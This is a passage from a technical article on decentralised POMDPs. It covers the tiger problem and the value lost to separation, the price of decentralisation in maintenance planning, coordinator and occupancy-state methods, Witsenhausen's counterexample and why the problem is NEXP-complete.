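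More cautious rules lose less, but none of them does better than listening again. A rule for the second step assigns one of three actions to each of the two sounds an agent might have heard, so each agent has nine possible rules. The two agents together have 81 pairs of rules. The table gives some of these pairs, all preceded by one step of listening.

| Second-step rules | Expected reward at the second step | Two-step total |
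|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −4 |
| Agent 1 opens the right door if it heard "left" and otherwise listens; agent 2 listens | −4.75 | −6.75 |
| Both open the right door if they heard "left", and otherwise listen | −5.81 | −7.81 |
| Agent 1 opens the door opposite its sound; agent 2 listens | −7.5 | −9.5 |
| Both open the door opposite their sound | −12.18 | −14.18 |
| Both open the right door, whatever they heard | −15 | −17 |

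None of the 81 pairs earns more than −2 at the second step. Unless both agents listen at the first step, they earn −15 or less at that step and get no information. The best decentralised team therefore listens twice and earns −4. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) reports the same optimal value for two steps.

Of the 44 units between the state-seeing expert and the team, about 29.2 are lost to what nobody sees and about 14.8 to separation.

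Each agent has heard only one sound, but that is enough evidence to open a door if both agents act on it, so weak evidence does not explain the 14.8. An agent that has heard "left" believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. If its partner were certain to open the same door, opening the right-hand door would earn $0.85(20) - 0.15(50) = 9.5$ on average. If its partner listens, the same choice earns $0.85(9) - 0.15(101) = -7.5$.

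In a variant that Oliehoek and colleagues call Skewed Dec-Tiger, the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8, and both agents know this. That is weaker evidence than a single sound, but the agents share it, so they can open the right-hand door together on the first step and expect $0.8(20) - 0.2(50) = 6$. The tiger's position then resets to even odds. Oliehoek and colleagues report an optimal value of 11.19 for four steps, which is this 6 plus the optimal 5.19 for three steps of the standard game.

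### Longer games

With a third step, the decentralised team can make a profit. Each agent listens twice and opens a door only if it has heard the same side both times. By then it has heard the correct side twice with probability 0.7225, the wrong side twice with probability 0.0225, and one of each with probability 0.255. At the third step the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome at the third step | Probability | Reward |
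|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.5220 | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 0.3685 | +9 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.0115 | −101 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 |

The average is 9.19, and subtracting 4 for the two steps of listening leaves 5.19, the published optimum. The second sound helps each agent judge where the tiger is, and it also reduces the chance that the agents open different doors from 25.5% to about 3%.

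The next table extends the comparison to six steps. The state-seeing expert earns 20 per step. The pooled values come from working backwards from the last step, using the expert's belief about the tiger. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion* gives the optimal decentralised values, and Oliehoek and colleagues report the same figures for three and four steps.

| Steps | State-seeing expert | Pooled-observation expert | Best decentralised policy | Lost to what nobody sees | Lost to separation |
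|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10.8 | −4.0 | 29.2 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 60 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 47.0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 80 | 22.7 | 4.8 | 57.3 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 26.8 | 7.0 | 73.2 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 120 | 35.1 | 10.4 | 84.9 | 24.7 |

The loss to separation falls when the third step is added, then more than doubles with the fourth. The fourth step lowers the decentralised optimum from 5.19 to 4.80 because the team cannot stop early and must use the extra step. One optimal plan is to listen three times and open only if all three sounds agree. This raises the expected reward from the last step by 1.61, to 10.80, but the extra listening subtracts 2. The pooled-observation expert gains much more from a fourth step, because it can often open a door at the second step and again at the fourth.

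For much longer games, the exact decentralised optimum is not available, but Koops and colleagues give lower and upper bounds. Over 100 steps, the best policy they list earns 170.9, and no decentralised policy can earn more than 206.4, or about 2.1 per step. A pooled-observation expert can listen until both sounds agree and then open, which takes 1.34 steps of listening per opening on average and earns about 6.5 per step. In the long run, the agents therefore lose at least about 4.4 per step because they cannot pool their observations, and at most about 13.5 because some of the state is hidden from both.

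The tiger problem is an extreme case. In a task where two robots push boxes, Koops and colleagues calculate that an expert that sees the state earns 2,628 over 100 steps, while the best decentralised policy earns between 2,434 and 2,453. The two sources together reduce reward by about 7%. In their Mars rover task, also over 100 steps, the total loss is between 8% and 14%. These figures do not show how much of the loss comes from each source.

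### The price of decentralisation in maintenance planning

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, set out to measure the second part of the gap for teams that learn. They work with costs, and define the *price of decentralisation* as

$$\Delta_{\text{dec}} = \frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*}{C^*} \times 100\%,$$

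where $C_{\text{dec}}$ is the expected cost of a decentralised policy and $C^*$ that of the best centralised one. Their centralised controller sees inspection results but not the true condition of the components, so it is a pooled-observation expert. The measure is the value gap divided by the expert's cost, except that $C_{\text{dec}}$ can come from any decentralised policy, including one that has learned badly.

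Dividing the loss by the expert's cost makes systems of different sizes easier to compare, but the resulting percentage depends on where zero is set on the scale. In the two-step tiger problem, the 14.8 lost to separation is 137% of the pooled-observation expert's reward. Adding 10 to the reward at every step, whatever the team does, would change neither the best policies nor the loss of 14.8, but that loss would then be 48% of the expert's reward.

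The test systems have four components, each with its own agent. A component can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and it deteriorates at random. At each step its agent can do nothing, repair it or inspect it. Inspections are imperfect, and an agent that doesn't inspect gets no information about its component. A repair costs between 30 and 90, an inspection costs between 3 and 8, and intervening adds a fixed charge of 4. The team also incurs a cost of 750 times the probability that the whole system has failed. Later costs count for less, with a discount factor of 0.8.

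The researchers vary how many of a system's four components must work for the system to work. A *series* system needs all four, and a *parallel* system needs only one. They estimate $C^*$ with SARSOP, a planning program for POMDPs. They then train nine learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each, and estimate costs from 100,000 simulated runs per policy. They use the best checkpoint from each training run, and the headline averages include only the best of the ten runs for each algorithm. The average price rises from 0.3% in the series system to 10.3% in the parallel one. Among the algorithms that the researchers class as decentralised, the best in the parallel system is IACC-PS, with a price of 6.3%.

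Redundancy makes an agent's best action depend more on components it doesn't observe. In a series system every component has to work, so an agent can decide mostly from its own component's condition. In a parallel system, a repair may be a waste of money if another component is in good condition, but essential if the others are about to fail. SARSOP's policy for the parallel system lets the two components that are most expensive to repair fail, and coordinates inspections and repairs of the other two.

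The IACC-PS policy also abandons the two expensive components, but it coordinates repairs of the two cheaper ones without any inspections. One agent repairs its component every five steps from step 4, and the other every five steps from step 7. This schedule works as a convention because, without inspections, neither agent learns anything its partner doesn't know, and each agent's belief about its own component changes predictably. The policy costs 53.6, compared with 50.4 for SARSOP's policy and 70.2 for the best simple inspection-and-repair rule the researchers found.

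### How much of the measured price is due to missing information

Separate observations cannot account for all of the 10.3% loss. That figure is an average over seven algorithms, and one of them, DCMAC, uses all four agents' information to choose each action. It differs from central control only in choosing the four actions separately. This need not reduce the reward, because a deterministic central policy can be written as one rule per agent when every agent has the pooled information. DCMAC's 6.8% loss in the parallel system must therefore come from learning.

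The next table groups the algorithms by what they observe when acting, using the costs of the best runs that Bhustali and colleagues report. The two "fully central" learners observe everything and choose the joint action as a whole.

| Components needed | SARSOP's cost | Loss of the fully central learners | Loss of DCMAC | Mean loss of the six learners with local information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
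| 4 of 4 (series) | 747.5 | 0.3–0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 2.6–2.9% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 2.2–3.7% | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| 1 of 4 (parallel) | 50.4 | 0.8–1.0% | 6.8% | 10.9% |

When three components are needed, the learners with local information lose slightly less than the fully central ones, so learning error alone could account for all of the loss. In the parallel system, the fully central learners lose 1% or less, so the task is learnable with pooled information and a joint choice. But DCMAC, which also has pooled information, loses more than IACC-PS, which acts on local information alone.

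Two simpler games in the paper show how coordination can fail even when no information is missing. In one, the Climb Game, two agents receive no observations. The best joint action gives a reward of 11, but either agent is heavily penalised if it plays its part of that action while the other plays the second-best option. The fully centralised learners find the best joint action, while DCMAC consistently converges to one with a reward of 7.

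The other game has two components that have already failed, and both agents know it. In a parallel system it is best to repair only the cheaper one. Value decomposition networks, one of the algorithms tested, approximate the team's reward by adding a separate score for each agent's action. If they fit all four joint actions equally well, each agent's score for repairing exceeds its score for doing nothing by

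$$\frac{c_f}{2} - c_i,$$

where $c_f$ is the penalty for system failure and $c_i$ is the cost of repairing component $i$. This is the same in series and parallel systems, so when the penalty is large both agents repair in both. That is correct in the series system and wasteful in the parallel one. Redundancy therefore makes learning harder for some algorithms as well as making other agents' observations more relevant, and both effects raise the measured price.

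The percentage also rises steadily partly because a system with more spare components costs less to run. In absolute terms, the seven algorithms in the headline average cost about 2.0 more than SARSOP's policy in the series system, 6.6 more with one spare component, 7.8 more with two and 5.2 more with three. The percentages followed the same trend when the comparison was repeated with two and three components, and with a smaller failure penalty.

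Choosing the best of ten runs makes the averages lower than a single training run would typically give. In the parallel system, IAC-PS, an algorithm that trains without central information, had a best cost of 57.9, but two of its ten runs ended at about 222.

These results put an upper limit on the loss that no decentralised policy could avoid. IACC-PS is decentralised, so the best decentralised policy for the parallel system costs at most 53.6. That is 6.3% more than the policy SARSOP found, but SARSOP reached its 48-hour time limit without proving its policy optimal. Its approximate lower limit on the cost of any centralised policy is 43.7, and relative to that figure the unavoidable loss could be as high as 23%. The experiment does not establish that the unavoidable loss is above zero, because it does not show that every decentralised policy costs more than the best centralised one.

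## Why an agent must reason about what its teammates have seen

A single controller with imperfect sensors can forget most of what it has observed. Like the pooled-observation expert, it needs only its belief about the state, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Under any plan, the belief determines how likely every later state, observation and reward is, so two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same plan. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) restates the resulting theorem that some optimal policy chooses each action from the belief alone, and that a planner can find it by working backwards from the last step. As long as it has only listened, an agent alone in the tiger's corridor could therefore just track how many more times it has heard "left" than "right". Hearing "left" five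 times and "right" three times leaves it exactly as sure as hearing "left" twice.

An agent with a partner needs more than the tally. Suppose both agents have listened once and agent 1 has heard "left", so it is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. The table gives agent 1's expected reward at the next step for four rules its partner might follow.

| Partner's rule | Agent 1 opens the right door | Agent 1 listens |
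|---|---|---|
| Always listen | −7.5 | −2.0 |
| Always open the right door | +9.5 | −7.5 |
| Open the door opposite its sound | −12.2 | −7.5 |
| Open the right door if it heard "left", otherwise listen | +1.6 | +3.7 |

Agent 1 is equally sure about the tiger in every row, but only in the second row should it open the door. For the last two rows it also needs to know how likely each combination of tiger and partner's sound is, given that it heard "left" itself:

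| | Partner heard "left" | Partner heard "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

The first column sums to 0.745, the probability that the partner heard the same side. If, for example, the partner opens the right door only after hearing "left", agent 1 earns an average of $0.7225(20) + 0.0225(-50) + 0.1275(9) + 0.1275(-101) \approx 1.6$ by opening the right door too.

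### The multi-agent belief and its circularity

The second table is an example of a *multi-agent belief*, a probability distribution over the state and the teammates' histories together:

$$b_i(s, h_{-i}) = P(s, h_{-i} \mid h_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Agent $i$ can use it to calculate the expected immediate reward of an action $a_i$:

$$\sum_{s,\,h_{-i}} b_i(s, h_{-i})\, R\big(s, a_i, \pi_{-i}(h_{-i})\big).$$

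This calculation uses the teammates' policies $\pi_{-i}$ to map each possible history to an action. The belief itself also depends on these policies, because the teammates' earlier actions changed the state and the observations.

Even the agent's belief about the tiger can depend on its partner's policy. Suppose agent 1 listens twice and hears "left" both times. If its partner also listened twice, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. If the partner opened a door at the second step, the tiger moved at random and the second sound was noise, so the probability is 0.5. If the partner's rule was to open the right door only after hearing "left", agent 1 has to average over both possibilities, which gives 0.59.

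Agent 1 needs its partner's policy to form a belief, and it needs that belief to choose its own policy. Its partner is in the same position, so neither can finish choosing a policy before the other.

A planner can simplify the problem by fixing every agent's policy but one. The remaining agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, with its teammates' histories as part of the hidden state. The planner solves that problem, moves on to the next agent, and repeats until changing any one agent's policy would not improve the team's performance. Nair and colleagues proposed a planner of this kind in the paper that introduced the two-agent tiger problem. Nayyar and colleagues call the resulting policies *person-by-person optimal* and warn that they are generally not the best the team could do.

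The tiger problem has a bad solution of this type. Suppose that, after listening once, both agents open the right door regardless of what they heard. An agent that heard "right" believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is behind that door. But because its partner will open the right door anyway, opening it too earns −39.5 on average, compared with −84.5 for listening and −100 for opening the left door. Neither agent can gain by changing its rule alone, yet the team averages −15 at this step, when it would get −2 if both agents listened.

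### A coordinator that knows only what everyone knows

Nayyar and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing all the rules together. They divide the agents' information into common information, which every agent has, and private information. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the common information. At each step, it gives every agent a *prescription*, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action, and the agent applies it mechanically.

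This turns the team problem into a POMDP with one decision-maker, the coordinator. The hidden state is the original state plus everyone's private information, the actions are combinations of prescriptions, and the observations are whatever becomes common knowledge. The single-agent theorem applies again, so the coordinator needs only a belief over that larger hidden state. It doesn't have to guess how the agents will behave, because it chose their prescriptions.

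The team can act without a real coordinator because the coordinator's calculations use only common information, so each agent can repeat them and look up its own prescription. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every strategy for the coordinator has a decentralised strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

A three-step tiger problem in which each agent learns the other's sound one step late illustrates one step of the method. Both agents listen twice. Before the last step, their first sounds are common information, but their second sounds are still private. Suppose both first sounds were "left".

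1. From the common information, the coordinator believes that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, as the pooled-observation expert does after two matching sounds.
2. It extends this to a belief over the tiger and the two private sounds. For example, the probability that the tiger is on the left and both second sounds were "left" is $0.97 \times 0.7225 \approx 0.70$.
3. It compares the 81 pairs of prescriptions. The best is for both agents to open the right door whatever they heard last, which earns $0.97(20) - 0.03(50) \approx 17.9$. If each agent opened that door only after hearing "left" again, and otherwise listened, the team would earn 15.3.
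4. Each agent applies its prescription. An agent whose second sound was "right" opens the right door too.

If the first sounds differ, the coordinator's belief about the tiger returns to 0.5, and its best choice is to have both agents listen. Over the three steps this plan earns 8.8 on average, which is more than the 5.2 available when the agents never share what they hear and less than the 13.0 available when they share it immediately.

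In a longer task, the coordinator would update its belief from any new information that became common to all agents. The update depends on the prescriptions it has issued. For example, if agents can see each other's actions, an agent that opens a door under the rule "open only if you heard 'left'" reveals that it heard "left", but under the rule "open regardless of what you heard" it reveals nothing about what it heard.

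Planning separately for each possible value of the common information also saves work. In the example, an agent's choice at the third step can depend on both first sounds and its own second one. These three sounds have eight combinations, which gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ rules per agent and about 43 million pairs of rules. The coordinator instead compares 81 pairs for each of the four combinations of first sounds, or 324 in all. In a smaller example with one decision and binary variables, Nayyar and colleagues reduce 256 comparisons to 32.

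Using a coordinator reduces computation less when more information stays private. An agent that has heard $t$ private sounds has $2^t$ possible histories, so the coordinator must choose among $3^{2^t}$ prescriptions for that agent alone. In the worst case, planning still takes a great deal of computation.

### Occupancy states

In the standard tiger problem, the agents share nothing after the start. A coordinator would learn nothing during play, so it could write the whole plan in advance. Dibangoye and colleagues developed a formulation suited to this kind of planning. As *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) recounts, they introduced the *occupancy state* so that a planner could select the rules of all agents at once. With no shared information, it is the probability of each combination of state and joint history under the rules chosen so far:

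$$\eta_t(s, h) = P(s_t = s,\, h_t = h \mid b_0, \delta_0, \dots, \delta_{t-1}).$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the joint decision rule for step $t$, with one rule per agent. The expected reward for that step is the average over the occupancy state,

$$\rho(\eta_t, \delta_t) = \sum_{s,\,h} \eta_t(s, h)\, R(s, \delta_t(h)).$$

*Decentralized Transmission Policies for Energy Harvesting Devices* (2016) uses the same construction for a network of battery-powered transmitters, where the average is over the devices' battery levels. Given $\eta_t$ and $\delta_t$, the next occupancy state follows with certainty:

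$$\eta_{t+1}\big(s', (h, a, o)\big) = \sum_s \eta_t(s, h)\, T(s' \mid s, a)\, O(o \mid a, s'), \qquad a = \delta_t(h).$$

The Dec-POMDP has become a deterministic MDP whose states are probability distributions and whose actions are joint decision rules. A planner can solve it backwards with

$$V_t(\eta) = \max_{\delta}\,\big[\rho(\eta, \delta) + V_{t+1}(\eta')\big],$$

where $\eta'$ is the occupancy state that follows $\eta$ under $\delta$.

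After both agents have listened once in the tiger problem, the occupancy state has eight entries, each with a probability. Four are for a tiger on the left: both agents heard "left" (0.361), only agent 1 did (0.064), only agent 2 did (0.064), or neither did (0.011). The other four are their mirror images, for a tiger on the right. Averaging the rewards over the eight entries, weighted by their probabilities, gives the value of any of the 81 pairs of rules for the second step.

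*$\epsilon$-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) stresses that players generally cannot see the occupancy state when they act. Agents in a cooperative team don't need to see it, because the planner has already turned it into a rule for each agent. The same paper notes that the occupancy state reduces to the state under full observability, and to an ordinary belief when all actions and observations are public.

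### Signalling in Witsenhausen's counterexample

An agent can infer what its teammates saw, but it can also choose its action partly to inform a teammate, which is called *signalling*. The classic example is a control theory problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968 as a counterexample to the idea that linear rules are always best when the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic.

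Two controllers try to bring a number to zero. It starts at $X_0$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees $X_0$ exactly and adds $U_1$, at a cost of $k^2 U_1^2$. The second sees the result only through noise and subtracts $U_2$, at no cost. The team also pays the square of whatever is left:

$$X_1 = X_0 + U_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N, \qquad X_2 = X_1 - U_2,$$

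$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[k^2 U_1^2 + X_2^2\right].$$

The noise $N$ is normal with variance 1. The standard parameters are $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$. One controller has perfect information but is penalised for acting, while the other acts without penalty but has only a noisy observation.

*Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Rotkowitz, 2006) describes a *classical* information pattern as one in which each controller has access to everything available at earlier times. The second controller would then know $X_0$, so the first could do nothing and the second could subtract $X_0$ exactly. Both rules are linear, and the cost is 0.

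Linear rules are also best in more complicated problems with a classical information pattern. A later controller knows the earlier actions, so it can subtract their effects from what it observes. Earlier controllers therefore cannot make its estimate more or less accurate. Its best estimate is a linear function of Gaussian observations, and the action that minimises a quadratic cost is a linear function of that estimate.

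In Witsenhausen's problem, the second controller cannot subtract $U_1$ because it doesn't know its value. The first controller can choose $X_1$ to make it easier for the second to estimate $X_1$ from a noisy observation. The table shows the resulting costs at the standard parameters, assuming the second controller responds optimally.

| First controller's rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cancel the whole number | 1 |
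| Do nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Move the number to +5 or −5, whichever has the same sign | 0.4043 |
| The same with the best choice of two levels | 0.3648 |
| Staircase with two flat steps on each side of zero | 0.190 |
| Staircase with five slightly sloped steps on each side | 0.16692 |

The exact linear figure and the best two-level cost come from *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026). The staircase costs come from *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014), which found the five-step solution by numerical search.

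Zhu and Başar show by hand that two levels are enough to beat every linear rule. Suppose the first controller moves the number to +4 if it is positive and to −4 if it is negative. The expected cost of doing so is

$$k^2\left(\sigma^2 + 4^2 - 8\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\right) \approx 0.363.$$

The second controller uses only the sign of $Y$ and subtracts 4 or −4. This leaves exactly zero unless the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, which is so rare that it adds less than 0.011 to the cost. The total is below 0.3742, well under half the linear cost.

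As in the tiger problem, the second controller's belief depends on the first controller's rule. Suppose the second controller observes $Y = 3.1$. If the first controller does nothing, the second controller's best estimate of $X_1$ is $3.1 \times 25/26 \approx 2.98$. If the first controller uses the levels ±4, $X_1$ is almost certainly 4. The levels are a convention that would be of little use if the second controller expected a linear rule.

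The best linear pair is also person-by-person optimal. If the first controller's rule is linear, $X_1$ is Gaussian and the second controller's best reply is linear. If the second controller's rule is linear, the first controller's cost is quadratic in $U_1$, and its best reply is linear too. To lower the cost from 0.96 to 0.3648, both controllers have to change their rules together.

With more levels, the first controller moves the number a shorter distance and so spends less effort, but the levels must stay far enough apart for the second controller to distinguish them through the noise. For the standard parameters, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) finds levels at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8. Sloping the steps slightly saves a little more effort. *Slopey Quantizers Are Locally Optimal for Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Ajorlou and Jadbabaie,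 2016) shows that such sloped staircases are local optima with costs within a constant factor of the best possible.

### What is known about the optimum

An optimal pair of rules exists, but the exact optimum at the standard parameters was still unknown in November 2026. In October 2026, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) settled when linear rules are optimal. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every positive $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only if $k$ is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. At $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98, far above the standard $k = 0.2$, so the optimal rules there are nonlinear.

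Lu and Li also prove that no optimal rule for the first controller in that region is *tame*. Tame functions include polynomials, exponentials and any staircase with finitely many straight pieces. Under an optimal rule, the ratio of $X_1$ to $X_0$ does not converge as $X_0$ grows. The staircases found by numerical search therefore cannot be exactly optimal. Their cost may still be extremely close to the minimum, because large values of $X_0$ are very rare and the theorem concerns the exact form of the rule.

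How much signalling can reduce the cost depends on the parameters. Lu and Li cite a result by Mitter and Sahai that staircase rules can beat the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor along suitable sequences of parameters. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) derives a lower bound on the cost for a version in which the state is a vector of finite length. Earlier work had shown that, for infinitely long vectors, some staircase-like strategies are within a constant factor of the optimum for all parameters.

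Changing the objective can make linear rules optimal again, even if each controller observes the same things. *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* (Bansal and Basar, 1987) shows that linear rules suffice in a family of such problems when the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains one, because expanding $(X_0 + U_1 - U_2)^2$ gives a term in $U_1 U_2$. If the second controller had to estimate $X_0$ instead of $X_1$, that term would disappear and a linear rule would be best, even though the first controller could still signal. Rotkowitz shows that linear rules are also optimal if the team minimises the worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance instead of the average cost.

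With more controllers in a row, those in the middle must read one signal and send another with the same action. Zhu and Başar study a three-controller version in which the first two must use linear rules. With an initial variance of 25, they find three locally optimal plans. The plan with the lowest objective value, about 0.90, divides the work between the first two controllers. If the initial variance falls below about 21.9 or rises above about 28.2, a different plan becomes best and the controllers' rules change abruptly.

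### Static and partially nested teams

In a *static* team, no agent's action affects what another observes, so agents can't signal to each other through their actions. Radner showed in 1962 that for such a team, if the observations are Gaussian and the cost is a strictly convex quadratic function of the actions, a person-by-person optimum is also optimal for the team, and the best rules are linear.

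Agents in such a team still have to reason about each other. Suppose two agents estimate a number $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent $i$ sees $y_i$, which is $x$ plus independent noise of variance 1, and reports $u_i$. The team pays

$$(x - u_1)^2 + (x - u_2)^2 + (u_1 - u_2)^2,$$

so each agent wants to be close both to $x$ and to its partner. Given $y_1$, agent 1 expects both $x$ and $y_2$ to be $y_1/2$. If its partner reports $c\,y_2$, agent 1's best reply is to report

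$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{y_1}{2} + c\,\frac{y_1}{2}\right) = \frac{1 + c}{4}\, y_1.$$

Starting from $c = 0$, successive replies use the multipliers 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328 and so on, converging to 1/3. This is the only solution to the circular reasoning, and the agents can reach it from any starting point by replying to each other's rules.

The best decentralised rules are no longer difficult to find, but the value gap remains. The team's expected cost is 4/3, while an expert with pooled observations would have both agents report $(y_1 + y_2)/3$, for an expected cost of only 2/3.

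Ho and Chu extended this result in 1972 to teams whose actions do affect later observations, provided the information is *partially nested*, meaning that whenever one agent's action affects what another observes, the second agent also knows everything the first knew when it acted. The second agent can then use the first agent's policy to work out its action and subtract the effect, which turns the problem into a static one. Signalling is pointless because the receiver already has all the information the sender could convey. In a network of controllers, this condition holds if data travels between them at least as fast as the effects of their actions.

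Witsenhausen's problem violates the condition because $U_1$ affects $Y$, but the second controller doesn't know $X_0$. The tiger problem also violates it, because one agent can move the tiger by opening a door without the other knowing what the first had heard. The final step of the two-step tiger problem is a static team once both agents have listened, but Radner's theorem still doesn't apply. The agents choose among three separate actions instead of adjusting a number, so the cost is not a convex quadratic. Both agents may end up opening the right-hand door because neither can improve the result by changing only its own policy, even though a better joint policy exists.

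## The computational cost of finding the best decentralised policy

The most direct way to find the best decentralised policy is to evaluate every candidate. Over $H$ steps, an agent can face $1 + |\Omega_i| + \dots + |\Omega_i|^{H-1}$ different sequences of observations, and a deterministic policy assigns one of $|A_i|$ actions to each. The agent's own past actions add nothing to this count, because the policy and the observations already determine them. Agent $i$ therefore has

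$$|A_i|^{(|\Omega_i|^H - 1)/(|\Omega_i| - 1)}$$

deterministic policies. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two sounds, each extra step squares the number and then triples it.

| Steps | Policies per agent | Joint policies of the team | Policies of the pooled-observation expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 729 | 59,049 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 | about $10^{20}$ |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | about $2 \times 10^{14}$ | about $10^{81}$ |

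A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would take more than two days to check every joint policy for the four-step game and about 12 trillion years for the five-step game.

Planners avoid much of this work. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) describes a standard method that builds policies backwards from the last step and discards any policy that is never better than the alternatives, whatever the state or the other agents' behaviour. Other planners merge histories that call for the same behaviour, such as hearing "left" then "right" and hearing "right" then "left". Researchers have found the exact optimum for six steps, where there are about $10^{60}$ joint policies.

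In a team, changing what agent 1 does after hearing "left" can change what agent 2 should do after either sound, so a planner cannot choose the action for each local history separately. The pooled-observation expert has far more policies than the team, but its planning problem is easier because it can choose the best action for each joint history separately. The number of candidate policies therefore doesn't explain the difficulty by itself.

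### Why the problem is NEXP-complete

Complexity theorists classify problems that have yes-or-no answers. For a given Dec-POMDP, the question is whether some joint policy has an expected reward of at least $K$. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, meaning at most $2^{n^k}$ steps for an input of length $n$ and some constant $k$. The solution may be exponentially long. A problem is NEXP-complete if it is in NEXP and a computer can translate every other problem in NEXP into it in polynomial time.

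Bernstein and colleagues prove that deciding whether any joint policy achieves at least a given expected reward is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This holds even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. The limit on the horizon keeps joint policies at most exponentially long, so a computer can write one down and evaluate it in exponential time. Without the limit, the problem is at least as hard.

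The hardness proof translates a tiling puzzle, already known to be NEXP-complete, into a decentralised control problem. The puzzle specifies a board with $n$ squares on each side, several types of tile, which types may sit side by side or one above the other, and which type belongs in the top-left corner. The question is whether the board can be filled under these rules. Specifying the size of a 1,024 by 1,024 board takes only a few digits, but a solution lists more than a million tiles.

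Bernstein and colleagues published the simpler version in 2000. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals the first to agent 1 and the second to agent 2, one bit at a time. This takes 40 steps for the 1,024-by-1,024 board. Each agent then names a tile. The team receives a reward of 0 if the answers pass every check below, and −1 otherwise.

- If the two squares are the same, the tiles must be the same.
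- If agent 1's square is the top-left corner, its tile must be the corner type.
- If agent 1's square is immediately to the left of agent 2's, or immediately above it, the puzzle must allow the two tiles in that arrangement.

Each agent's policy amounts to a table that assigns a tile to each square. If the puzzle has a solution, the agents can agree on it in advance and always receive 0. Conversely, if they always receive 0, the first check forces their two tables to be identical, and the other checks force the shared table to be a solution. The Dec-POMDP stays small because its state records only a few facts about the squares, such as whether they are adjacent, and not the squares themselves.

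For example, suppose a 4 by 4 board uses red and blue tiles, the corner must be red, and the only pair allowed side by side is red with blue on its right. Vertical pairs are unrestricted. Nobody can fill this board, because the second tile in a row would have to be blue to follow the first and red to precede the third. A controller that sees both squares still receives 0 every time by naming red for agent 1's square and blue for agent 2's when agent 1's is immediately to the left, and red for both otherwise. Separate agents could have agent 1 always name red and agent 2 always name blue. They would pass every check on neighbouring squares but fail whenever both got the same square, which happens one time in 16.

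Bernstein and colleagues connect their result to a 1991 theorem by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, which implies that two provers who cannot communicate with each other can convince a much weaker verifier of the answer to any problem in NEXP. The verifier can compare the provers' answers, much as an investigator compares the accounts of two suspects questioned in separate rooms.

In the 2000 construction, neither agent sees whether the squares are adjacent, so the pooled observations don't reveal the state. The paper left open whether a two-agent Dec-MDP is as hard, and the 2002 journal version settled the question with a new construction. In it, the agents first name their tiles and then repeat their squares bit by bit. The environment then computes whether the squares are adjacent, and it can safely reveal the result because the agents have already answered. To deter misreporting, the environment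 stores one random bit of each agent's square and shows that bit only to the other agent. An agent that misreports its square doesn't know which bit will be checked, so it risks a penalty, and any such risk brings the expected reward below 0.

### Comparison with a single controller

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the corresponding problem for a single controller that cannot see the state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A planner for a single controller needs only polynomial memory because it can explore possible futures one branch at a time, keep only the best value from each, and reuse the memory. If the controller sees the state, the problem is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

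P lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside EXP (exponential time), which lies inside NEXP. Theorists have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. There is no such proof for POMDPs, because nobody has shown that P and PSPACE differ. If EXP and NEXP also differ, as most theorists believe, some Dec-POMDPs take more than exponential time to solve.

Garrido-Merchán says that partial observability and decentralisation each raise the problem by one complexity class, and that the two increases compound. This describes the path from an MDP to a POMDP to a Dec-POMDP. But a Dec-MDP is already NEXP-complete, so once observations are divided among the agents, adding uncertainty that would remain even if they pooled those observations doesn't raise the class further. Tessera and colleagues likewise infer that the hardness does not come from hidden states alone.

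### Approximate solutions and infinite horizons

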